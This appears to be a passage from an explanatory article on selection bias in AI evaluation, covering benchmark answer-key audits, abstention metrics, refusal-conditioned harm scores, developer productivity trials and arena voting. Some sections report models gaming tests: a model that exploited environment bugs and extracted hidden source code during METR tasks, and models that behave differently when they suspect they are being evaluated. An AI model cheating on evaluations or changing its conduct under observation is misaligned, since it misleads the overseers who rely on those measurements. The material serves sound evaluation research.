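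Many of the revisions concern the notation or the written solution, which graders don't use, so these numbers don't imply 1,143 wrong keys. The scores allow a rough estimate of how many repairs affected grading. For most of the models, the gain on the whole test was about 26% of the gain on questions whose problem or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Most of the faulty answers were simply incorrect, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

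Zhai and colleagues summarise the gain in accuracy as 7 to 10 points on the whole test and 30 to 40 points on the questions with a faulty problem or answer, though their main table shows a whole-test gain of 11.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column below is an estimate of each model's accuracy on the other questions, based on the 26% share.

| Model | Accuracy on repaired questions, before → after | Calibration error on them, before → after | Accuracy on all other questions |
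|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% → 48% | 70 → 39 | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 | 24% |

After the repairs, all five models did better on the repaired questions than on the rest. The enrichment formula suggests that this is because some of the repaired questions were easy. A sound question entered the exam only if it was hard enough that the filtering models got it wrong, but one with a wrong answer key could enter even if it was easy.

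But two other explanations are possible. The remaining questions include the 689 uncertain ones, and wrong keys among those would lower the figures in the last column. The repairs may also have moved the key towards the models' answers, because the model that proposed repairs saw earlier models' responses to the same question. Experts made the final decisions, but a model's plausible answer could still have influenced them.

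The repairs also lowered each model's calibration error on the repaired questions by about as much as they raised its accuracy, so the improvement came from marking more of its confident answers as correct. On the whole test, the error fell by only 7 to 10 points, leaving 32 to 63 points. The wrong keys that this audit corrected therefore explain only a small part of the models' apparent overconfidence, though wrong keys among the uncertain questions may explain some more.

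Zhai and colleagues suggest that low model confidence could help identify faulty questions. When they repaired a faulty problem statement, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. Low confidence can't reveal a wrong key on a sound question, because the model isn't given the key. The sign of that error is a highly confident answer that the grader marks wrong.

### Audits of selected questions

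An auditor who wants to find many wrong answer keys quickly will start with the questions that models fail. But this is another filter, so the error rate among the audited questions can be several times the rate in the whole benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public code repositories, with hidden tests as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the problem didn't specify. In 26, they checked for additional features, and the other seven had various faults. In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that the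 description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. Nobody reviewed the other 362, so the audit doesn't establish a rate for them. Their rate of this kind of fault is probably much lower, since a test that rejects correct solutions would have rejected o3's too. It may not be zero, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible, and that in one of them it recalled release notes mentioning a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't specify.

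The difference between 59.4% and 16.4% changes how to interpret the best published score at the time, which was 80.9%. If 59.4% of the entire benchmark had been impossible to solve fairly, that score would have been mostly evidence of memorisation. With 16.4% faulty, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6%, so the best models may simply have been close to that ceiling.

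OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Only these received a closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI divided both counts by all 731 tasks to get rates of 27.4% and 34.1%. It then withdrew its recommendation.

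Dividing by 731 avoids the inflated rate of 87% (249 out of 286). But it assumes that every unflagged task is sound, so the result is a lower bound if the reviewers were right about the flagged ones. They may have been too strict, because reviewers who see only suspicious tasks have reason to expect faults. Without some ordinary tasks mixed in, nobody can tell how often they would call a sound task broken.

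The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, the set of difficult mathematics problems it maintains. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

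| Benchmark | Questions reviewed closely | How the auditors chose them | Judged faulty or changed | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently | at least 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249 | at least 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 in the initial review | No selection before the AI-assisted review | 147 | 42% |

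These shares don't show that FrontierMath had the least careful authors, because its review covered more of the set and Epoch AI's count of corrections may include smaller errors than OpenAI's count of broken tasks. Difficult questions are also hard to check, whether or not anyone selected them by running models. A FrontierMath problem typically takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so authors and reviewers have more opportunities to make a mistake. A benchmark can therefore have many wrong answer keys even if no filter increased their share.

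### Why rechecking only failures raises scores

An error in the key can also raise a model's score. A wrong answer may be marked correct because the question's author made the same mistake, or an incomplete program may pass because the tests are too lenient. An auditor who rechecks only failures will miss these errors.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right according to the answer key. Errors in the key cause 30 of the model's correct answers to be marked wrong and 30 of its incorrect answers to be marked right, so its true score is also 80%. If an auditor reviews only the 200 failures and corrects the 30 errors among them, the score rises to 83%. Fixing half of the errors has made the score less accurate, because the other 30 are among the answers she didn't review.

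FutureHouse found a question in Humanity's Last Exam whose wrong answer key could reward a model for repeating a mistake. The question asked how long an opened single-dose ampoule stays usable in a sterile environment. The key was one hour, but FutureHouse concluded that this limit applies only to vials and that an ampoule's contents should be used immediately. It traced the confusion to a misleading slide in a presentation available online, and noted that AI research tools often reproduce the same mistake.

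In a newly filtered set, the filtering models should rarely match a wrong answer key, because the builder has already dropped the questions on which they matched the key. Most of the remaining wrong keys count against these models, so rechecking every key should raise their scores. Later models, and models with web search, may match more of the wrong keys.

Benchmarks that nobody filtered by failure can have many errors that help models as well as many that hurt them. In SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers most often chose overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. Broken tasks also don't always seem to hold models back. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even if they solved every task that the auditors considered sound, they must also have passed broken tasks amounting to 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Adding all the broken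 tasks to their score would count some of these successes twice, and removing only the broken tasks they failed would inflate the score.

Rechecking one model's failures can also distort a comparison. Suppose models A and B are equally good and a test of 1,000 questions has 45 wrong keys.

| Questions with wrong keys | Change in A's score if the key is corrected | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|
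| 15 where both models are right | +15 | +15 |
| 15 where A is right and B matches the wrong key | +15 | −15 |
| 15 where B is right and A matches the wrong key | −15 | +15 |

Correcting all 45 keys gives each model 15 more points. But if the auditor rechecks only A's failures, she finds only the first two groups. A then gains 30 points and B gains none, which puts A three percentage points ahead of an equally good model. A developer who investigates only its own model's failures could create this advantage unintentionally.

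### What a fair audit would require

A fair audit includes apparent successes as well as failures. Auditors can review failures at a higher rate if they also review a random sample of the rest and weight the results accordingly. For SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI could have also reviewed 60 random problems from the 362 it left out. If reviewers had found no faults in those 60, the true fault rate among the 362 would very likely be below about 5%, or 18 problems. The estimate for the whole benchmark would then have been between 16% and 20%, instead of "at least 16%".

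The reviewers shouldn't know whether a model passed a question or why the question is in the audit. Ideally, they solve it before they see the key or any model's answer, since a fluent wrong solution can persuade an expert who is short of time. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own judgement before reading the automated analysis, but after seeing the tests and the reference solution. The auditor should require equally strong evidence for corrections that raise a score and those that lower it, and then rescore every model with the corrected key.

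Zhai and colleagues followed some of these rules. Outside experts examined every question, and a model's success didn't count as proof that the key was right. But failure by several strong models could trigger another expert review, so a wrong key that the models happened to match would have been less likely to get one.

### When experts disagree about a hard question

Phan and colleagues argue that disagreement doesn't always mean the key is wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew a critical fact that the others had missed, such as a result in a decades-old paper. Some questions draw on their writers' own experiments, which an outsider can't easily look up. Others ask for the most plausible option, and a reviewer who expects a perfect answer may reject the key for the wrong reason. Similarly, when filtering lowered agreement among annotators, Phang and colleagues couldn't tell difficult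 examples from mislabelled ones.

The organisers' figures partly support this argument. At least one objection was raised to 25% of the health and science questions, and discussion between several reviewers and the question's author reduced the share in dispute to 18%. Difficulty alone is a less convincing explanation for the remaining disputes, because the reviewers had heard the author's case. Some of these questions may still have correct keys that only the author can defend.

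The models' answers can also help identify wrong keys. When a question is hard but sound, wrong answers should tend to vary, and better models should increasingly agree with the key. If the key is wrong, they should instead increasingly agree on a different answer. Such agreement is a reason to review the question, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong, because models can share a mistake.

Disputed questions also make high scores harder to interpret, whether the question's author or the expert panel is right. If expert panels reject the key on 18% of the questions, a model that always gives the panel's answer can't score above 82%. Differences between models near that level could depend mainly on how often each one matches the author's answer on the disputed questions.

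Removing every disputed question would create a new filter. Among the questions they didn't accept unchanged, Zhai and colleagues labelled roughly 67% to 77% of the problem statements in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain, and more than 92% of those in mathematics and biology as valid. A test without the uncertain questions would therefore contain a larger share of mathematics and biology, and fewer questions that require rare expertise. FutureHouse's smaller, vetted set may favour questions that AI tools can answer, because FutureHouse used such tools as well as people to validate the answers. Evaluators can publish scores with and without the disputed questions to show how much a comparison depends on them.

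## What happens when the system's own behaviour decides which cases count?

A system's own behaviour can filter test cases, as benchmark builders and auditors do. Some measures cover only the questions that a model answered, the requests it didn't refuse, or the runs in which it followed the rules. Each system is then scored on its own selection of cases, even if every system took the same test.

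### Unanswered questions

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while model B answers only 40 and gets 34 right. Accuracy on attempted questions is 85% for B and 60% for A. But B probably skipped the questions it found hard, and A may do better than B on the 40 questions B answered.

| Questions | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 that B answers | 36 (90%) | 34 (85%) |
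| The 60 that B skips | 24 (40%) | no answers |
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 34 (34%) |

You can't tell from the totals alone whether this is the case. The 60 questions A got right could include all 40 that B answered, or none of them. By the counting rule, B's 85% would also hold for the questions it skipped only if its decision to answer were unrelated to whether it would be right, and in that case abstaining would not be useful.

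Coverage is the share of cases on which a system gives an answer, which is 100% for A and 40% for B. A system can often raise its accuracy among attempted questions by lowering its coverage. If it states its confidence, an evaluator can measure this trade-off. She ranks the answers by confidence, keeps the most confident 20%, 40% and so on, and calculates the error rate among those she keeps. The results form a curve of error against coverage. For A, it might look like this:

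| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| 40% | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| 80% | 25 of 80 | 31% |
| 100% | 40 of 100 | 40% |

At 40% coverage, A's error rate is 7.5%, half of B's 15%. The comparison is fair even though the two models may have answered different sets of 40 questions, because both chose from the same 100 and the curve partly measures how well they choose.

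*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists two ways to summarise a curve of accuracy against coverage. One is the largest coverage at which accuracy stays above a chosen level, which suits a user who can tolerate a known error rate. The other averages accuracy over all confidence thresholds, which can hide that one model is better at low coverage and another at high coverage.

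Most benchmarks count an abstention as a failure. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

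$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for answering and zero for abstaining. The first is larger exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs one point, and at 90% it costs nine. Running the same test at several thresholds would also trace a curve of error against coverage, based on the model's own decisions to answer.

The accompanying OpenAI post, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

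| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. If scoring deducts more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads, assuming both models would have given the same answers under that rule. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini is also much lower, and that comparison is fair because both rates cover all the questions.

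The last column is less informative about the models' knowledge. If all of o4-mini's right answers were among the 48% of questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted, o4-mini would have scored 50% on those questions, compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini's 46%. gpt-5-thinking-mini's advantage may therefore come from skipping questions it would probably have got wrong.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, includes a similar pair of models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama gave false answers to 30.0% and Gemma to 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, though users might have found some of the missing answers useful.

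### A hallucination rate with a moving denominator

Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced a benchmark that separates these outcomes in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It originally had 6,000 factual questions, and its instructions told models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The benchmark reports accuracy, a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) and a hallucination rate:

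$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate contains only the questions a model did not get right, so it differs from model to model. Suppose two models each answer 10% of all questions wrongly and give no partly right answers. If one gets 80% right, its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%. If the other gets 20% right, its rate is 10/80, or 12.5%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers.

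A low rate can therefore come from a model that knows little and rarely answers. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the net score has a related weakness. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models they tested.

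On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The definitions of these measures let us estimate the missing figures for two of the models, if we set aside Gemini's partly right answers along with its abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
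|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | 68% | about 22% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Fable would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon would lead if the penalty were larger. To choose between them, readers need to know what share of all the test questions each system got right, got wrong and left unanswered. Reports should give these three numbers first, followed by the curve of error against coverage where confidence scores are available.

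An evaluator can also compare what two models know by scoring both on the questions that both answered. This usually favours the model that abstains more, because the shared set depends mostly on which questions that model was confident enough to answer. If the other model still scores higher, as A does on B's 40 questions, it probably knows more about those questions. Asking both models for a best guess on every question, in a separate run, avoids this bias.

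### Refused requests

Safety tests have a similar measure, which scores harm only on the requests that a model did not refuse. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents carry out malicious tasks that require several tools, such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport. A rubric gives each run a harm score between 0% and 100%, with credit for partial completion. The benchmark also reports the refusal rate and the average harm score among the tasks that the model did not refuse.

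The results are for 2024 models, but they show how much the set of accepted tasks can vary. The last column is calculated from the refusal rates and the 264 tasks in the public test set. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Prompt | Harm score, all tasks | Refused | Tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Direct request | 82.2% | 1.1% | 261 |
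| GPT-4o | Direct request | 48.4% | 48.9% | 135 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct request | 13.5% | 85.2% | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jailbreak | 68.7% | 16.7% | 220 |

With direct requests, a harm score calculated only on non-refused tasks would cover 39 tasks for Claude and almost the entire test for Mistral. The 39 may be unusually mild or easy. They may also include several versions of the same task, since the benchmark presents each task in four versions.

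A harm score that counts only the requests an agent doesn't refuse can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a cautious agent refuses 85 of 100 harmful requests and completes 12 of the other 15, while a compliant agent refuses none and completes 60. The cautious agent scores 80% and the compliant one 60%, although the compliant agent does five times as much harm. If an update made the cautious agent also refuse the three tasks it currently fails, its score would rise to 100% even though it would do no more harm than before.

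The measure works better for the narrower question Andriushchenko and colleagues asked, which was whether a jailbreak makes an agent less capable, so that it agrees to a task but does it badly. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. Neither model refused more than about one in six harmful tasks in this condition, so selection could not have changed these averages very much. Comparing the accepted harmful tasks with only their own harmless versions would have removed most of the remaining doubt.

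*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tests defences for agents on AgentHarm and reports the refusal rate alongside scores with and without refusals. All the defences made agents refuse more harmless tasks. Scores on harmless tasks fell much less when the researchers excluded refusals, which suggests that the agents lost points mainly by refusing tasks rather than by failing those they attempted. This inference is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the undefended agent had done about equally well on the tasks the defended agent refused and those it accepted.

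*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports how often the outcome was harmful when a model called a tool. For Mistral-7B the rate was 100%, based on only 23 calls, with a 95% interval from 85.7% to 100%. The interval accounts for the small sample, but it applies only to requests like those on which Mistral-7B calls a tool. Another model's rate would apply to a different group of requests.

Evaluators should therefore compare models mainly by harm over all requests and report the refusal rate beside it. They can add a score for non-refused requests if they state how many there were. For two models, the most informative version of this score covers the requests that both accepted.

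### Discarded runs

Evaluators also drop runs that went wrong. In June 2026, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the agent completes half of the time. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR's estimate uses more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

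GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs.

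| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Dropping the runs in which a model cheats isn't neutral, because it lets the model's behaviour decide which runs count. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing honestly once and cheating six times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 90% if cheating counts as success. The 75% covers only the runs in which the model didn't cheat, and these may be the ones where it happened to find an honest solution early.

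If the model cheats in all ten attempts at a task, dropping those attempts removes the task from the test. This happened to several of METR's long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. Without them, the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model completes a task within the rules, and counting it as success shows how often it gets past the grader. Neither shows how often it would succeed if it couldn't cheat, which is what most readers want to know. In the example, that rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90% if the honest attempts stayed the same. Cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three treatments.

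METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, relying instead on other benchmark results shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was right to publish all three estimates, because any one alone would have been misleading. A count of cheating runs for each task would also help. To learn what the model can do without cheating, an evaluator has to fix the bugs, clarify the rules and rerun the affected tasks.

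Technical failures can have a similar effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out about 16% of AgentHarm's tasks for Google's Gemini models because tools that needed no input caused an error. Gemini's scores therefore cover a different set of tasks from the other models' scores. An evaluator can easily fix this by rescoring the other models on the tasks that Gemini could run.

### Transcripts in which a model suspects a test

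Some models write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. An evaluator who compares transcripts with and without such remarks is sorting them by something the model did, so the two groups can differ in other ways. If the model misbehaves less often when it mentions a test, that alone doesn't show that suspicion improves its behaviour, or that it would behave worse in real use.

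Suppose 500 test runs use far-fetched scenarios and 500 use realistic ones. The model voices suspicion more often and misbehaves less often in the far-fetched scenarios, but within each kind of scenario, it misbehaves at the same rate whether or not it voices suspicion.

| Scenario | Misbehaviour when it states suspicion | Misbehaviour when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 6 of 300 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
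| Realistic | 10 of 50 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| All | 16 of 350 (4.6%) | 94 of 650 (14.5%) |

The overall ten-point gap comes entirely from the mix of scenarios. This kind of confusion could arise in practice. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, and plausibility could also affect whether a model goes along with the task.

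Comparing only repeated runs of the same scenario removes this problem, but others remain. A model that is already likely to refuse may go on to describe the request as a test of its limits, in which case the tendency to refuse causes the suspicion. The kind of test suspected also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats a request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of boundaries. In experiments with Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind. A single figure for all suspicious transcripts would therefore depend on how common each kind was.

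The group without stated suspicion is also mixed, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau looked for such cases in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In six open models, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. They then measured this pattern on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had another model judge whether the responses showed awareness. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.19 for every model. At least 93.9% of each model's responses were judged to show no awareness, which left little variation to correlate, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one.

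### What an intervention adds

An evaluator can better estimate the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested by varying that suspicion while keeping the scenarios the same, most simply by changing the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model trained to produce a particular marker in tests. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The experiment shows that such prompts can work, but it doesn't show how strongly ordinary models react to tests, because this model was trained to react.

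Another method is steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes such a test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the testers suppressed some internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model voiced suspicion much less often and misbehaved more. This is better evidence than splitting transcripts, because the scenarios did not change. But the suppressed features could also affect behaviour directly.

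Feng, Minegishi and colleagues examined that possibility in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). They identified neurons whose activity differed between sentences expressing suspicion and the other sentences in the same transcripts. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average level in the other sentences. Stated suspicion appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs before the intervention, depending on the model and benchmark, and in at most 1.4% afterwards. Fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

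In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell as well. The loss of the model's stated suspicion that it was being tested explained only 4% to 10% of this decrease, and refusals also fell in runs where the model had never voiced suspicion. The suppressed neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution and suppressed the neurons' other effects, about half of the lost refusals returned, while stated suspicion stayed rare. Unstated suspicion, which the intervention also appeared to weaken, could explain some of the remaining decrease.

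An intervention can introduce a new filter. At some steering strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses, which Heidari and colleagues excluded from their averages. The remaining responses come from prompts the model still answered, so the steered and unsteered averages may cover different prompts.

An evaluator who reports a gap between suspicious and other transcripts should give the number in each group, compare them within the same scenarios, and call the result an association. To estimate an effect, she should randomly assign runs to the intervention and compare all the treated runs with all the untreated ones. Comparing only the treated runs in which the model voiced no suspicion would reintroduce the selection effect. She should also include a control, such as steering by the same amount in a random direction, and check whether the intervention changes refusals in conversations that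 give no reason to suspect a test.

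## What happens when people choose the cases?

People filter cases when they decide whether to join a study, which tasks to submit or whether to report a result. Their choices often depend on what the study is meant to measure. For example, a developer who expects AI to save her a lot of time has the most reason to avoid an experiment that might make her work without it. METR ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment on AI and programming.

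### A trial with experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe METR's first trial. It involved 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial measured the relative change in completion time:

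$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The tools in METR's study are long out of date, but its design is still useful. Developers submitted their tasks before a coin flip assigned each one to a condition, so they couldn't pick easier tasks for one condition. They could still choose what to submit, and METR asked them to break up tasks that would take more than two hours. One developer said the tasks were typical but "sampled from the small end".

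Becker and colleagues also considered whether heavy users of AI might have declined to take part. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment. But after the trial, one participant said they would be unlikely to join another round, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.

### Why the follow-up was hard to read

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, and collected more than 800 tasks. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results did not reliably show the current effect of AI.

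| Group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part or to submit tedious tasks. The increase in refusals therefore doesn't only reflect enthusiasm for AI.

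METR concluded that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds these developers up. Based on conversations with participants, it also thinks the speed-up was larger in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the experiment "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The two trials are difficult to compare because selection became stronger between them, and the tools may also have improved.

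METR's conclusion about the direction of the bias depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, holding back tasks would make the experiment smaller but not bias it. The first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about the average effect. They could still be right that AI helps more with one task than another, and a tenfold difference like the one in the example above is unlikely to be entirely imagined.

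A later analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, explored how large the bias might be. Adjusting for the kinds of tasks and developers that the experiment may have missed gave a speed-up of 20%, compared with about 6% in the experiment overall. The adjustment used values chosen to favour a high speed-up, so 20% illustrates how large a speed-up selection could hide and is not a best guess.

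### What randomisation can't repair

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks to do. (The numbers are invented.)

| Kind of task | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Tedious | 30 | 4 | 1 |

Without AI, all 100 tasks would take 260 hours. With AI they would take 170, or 35% less. But the developer holds back 20 of the tedious tasks and submits the other 80. A coin flip for each task then puts about 40 in each group, 35 ordinary and five tedious. The average task takes 2.25 hours without AI and 1.875 hours with it, so AI seems to save 17% of the time.

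This is the correct saving for the submitted tasks, because the two groups are alike, but it is only half as large as the saving across all the developer's work. The coin flip balances the submitted tasks between the two groups and doesn't affect which tasks the developer submits.

Developers can also drop tasks after the coin flip. Some developers in METR's second experiment were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If the developer in the example skips the five tedious tasks that she has to do without AI, the average time in that group falls to two hours, and the apparent saving shrinks to 6%. The groups now differ, so the result is wrong even for the submitted tasks. An evaluator can detect this loss by comparing the finished tasks with the assigned ones, but has no record of tasks that nobody submitted.

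### Experiments with fewer choices

METR listed several ways to reduce the problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to follow the rules. Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove much of the reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. METR also planned to use questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of AI agents working alone, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

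Researchers can also give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

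Participants in the pilot couldn't choose their task, and nobody had to work without AI. But unlike the earlier trials, the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, which METR chose, and the speed-up could be quite different on another.

### Votes on a public comparison site

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now simply as Arena, lets the public compare language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and can vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π and assumes that

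$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose the prompts, so its scores measure how well models answer what those visitors ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the site attracts many software developers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix also changes over time, with the share of non-English prompts rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

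Visitors also choose whether to vote. Suppose there are 500 comparisons between models A and B. Visitors clearly prefer A in 200 of them, and half of those visitors vote. Visitors slightly prefer B in the other 300, but only a fifth of them vote. A wins by 100 votes to 60, although most visitors preferred B. Correcting this would require knowing how often people with each preference vote, which can't be worked out from the votes alone. The same bias can affect reward models that developers train or test on such votes.

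Arena's operators decide which models appear. Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users.

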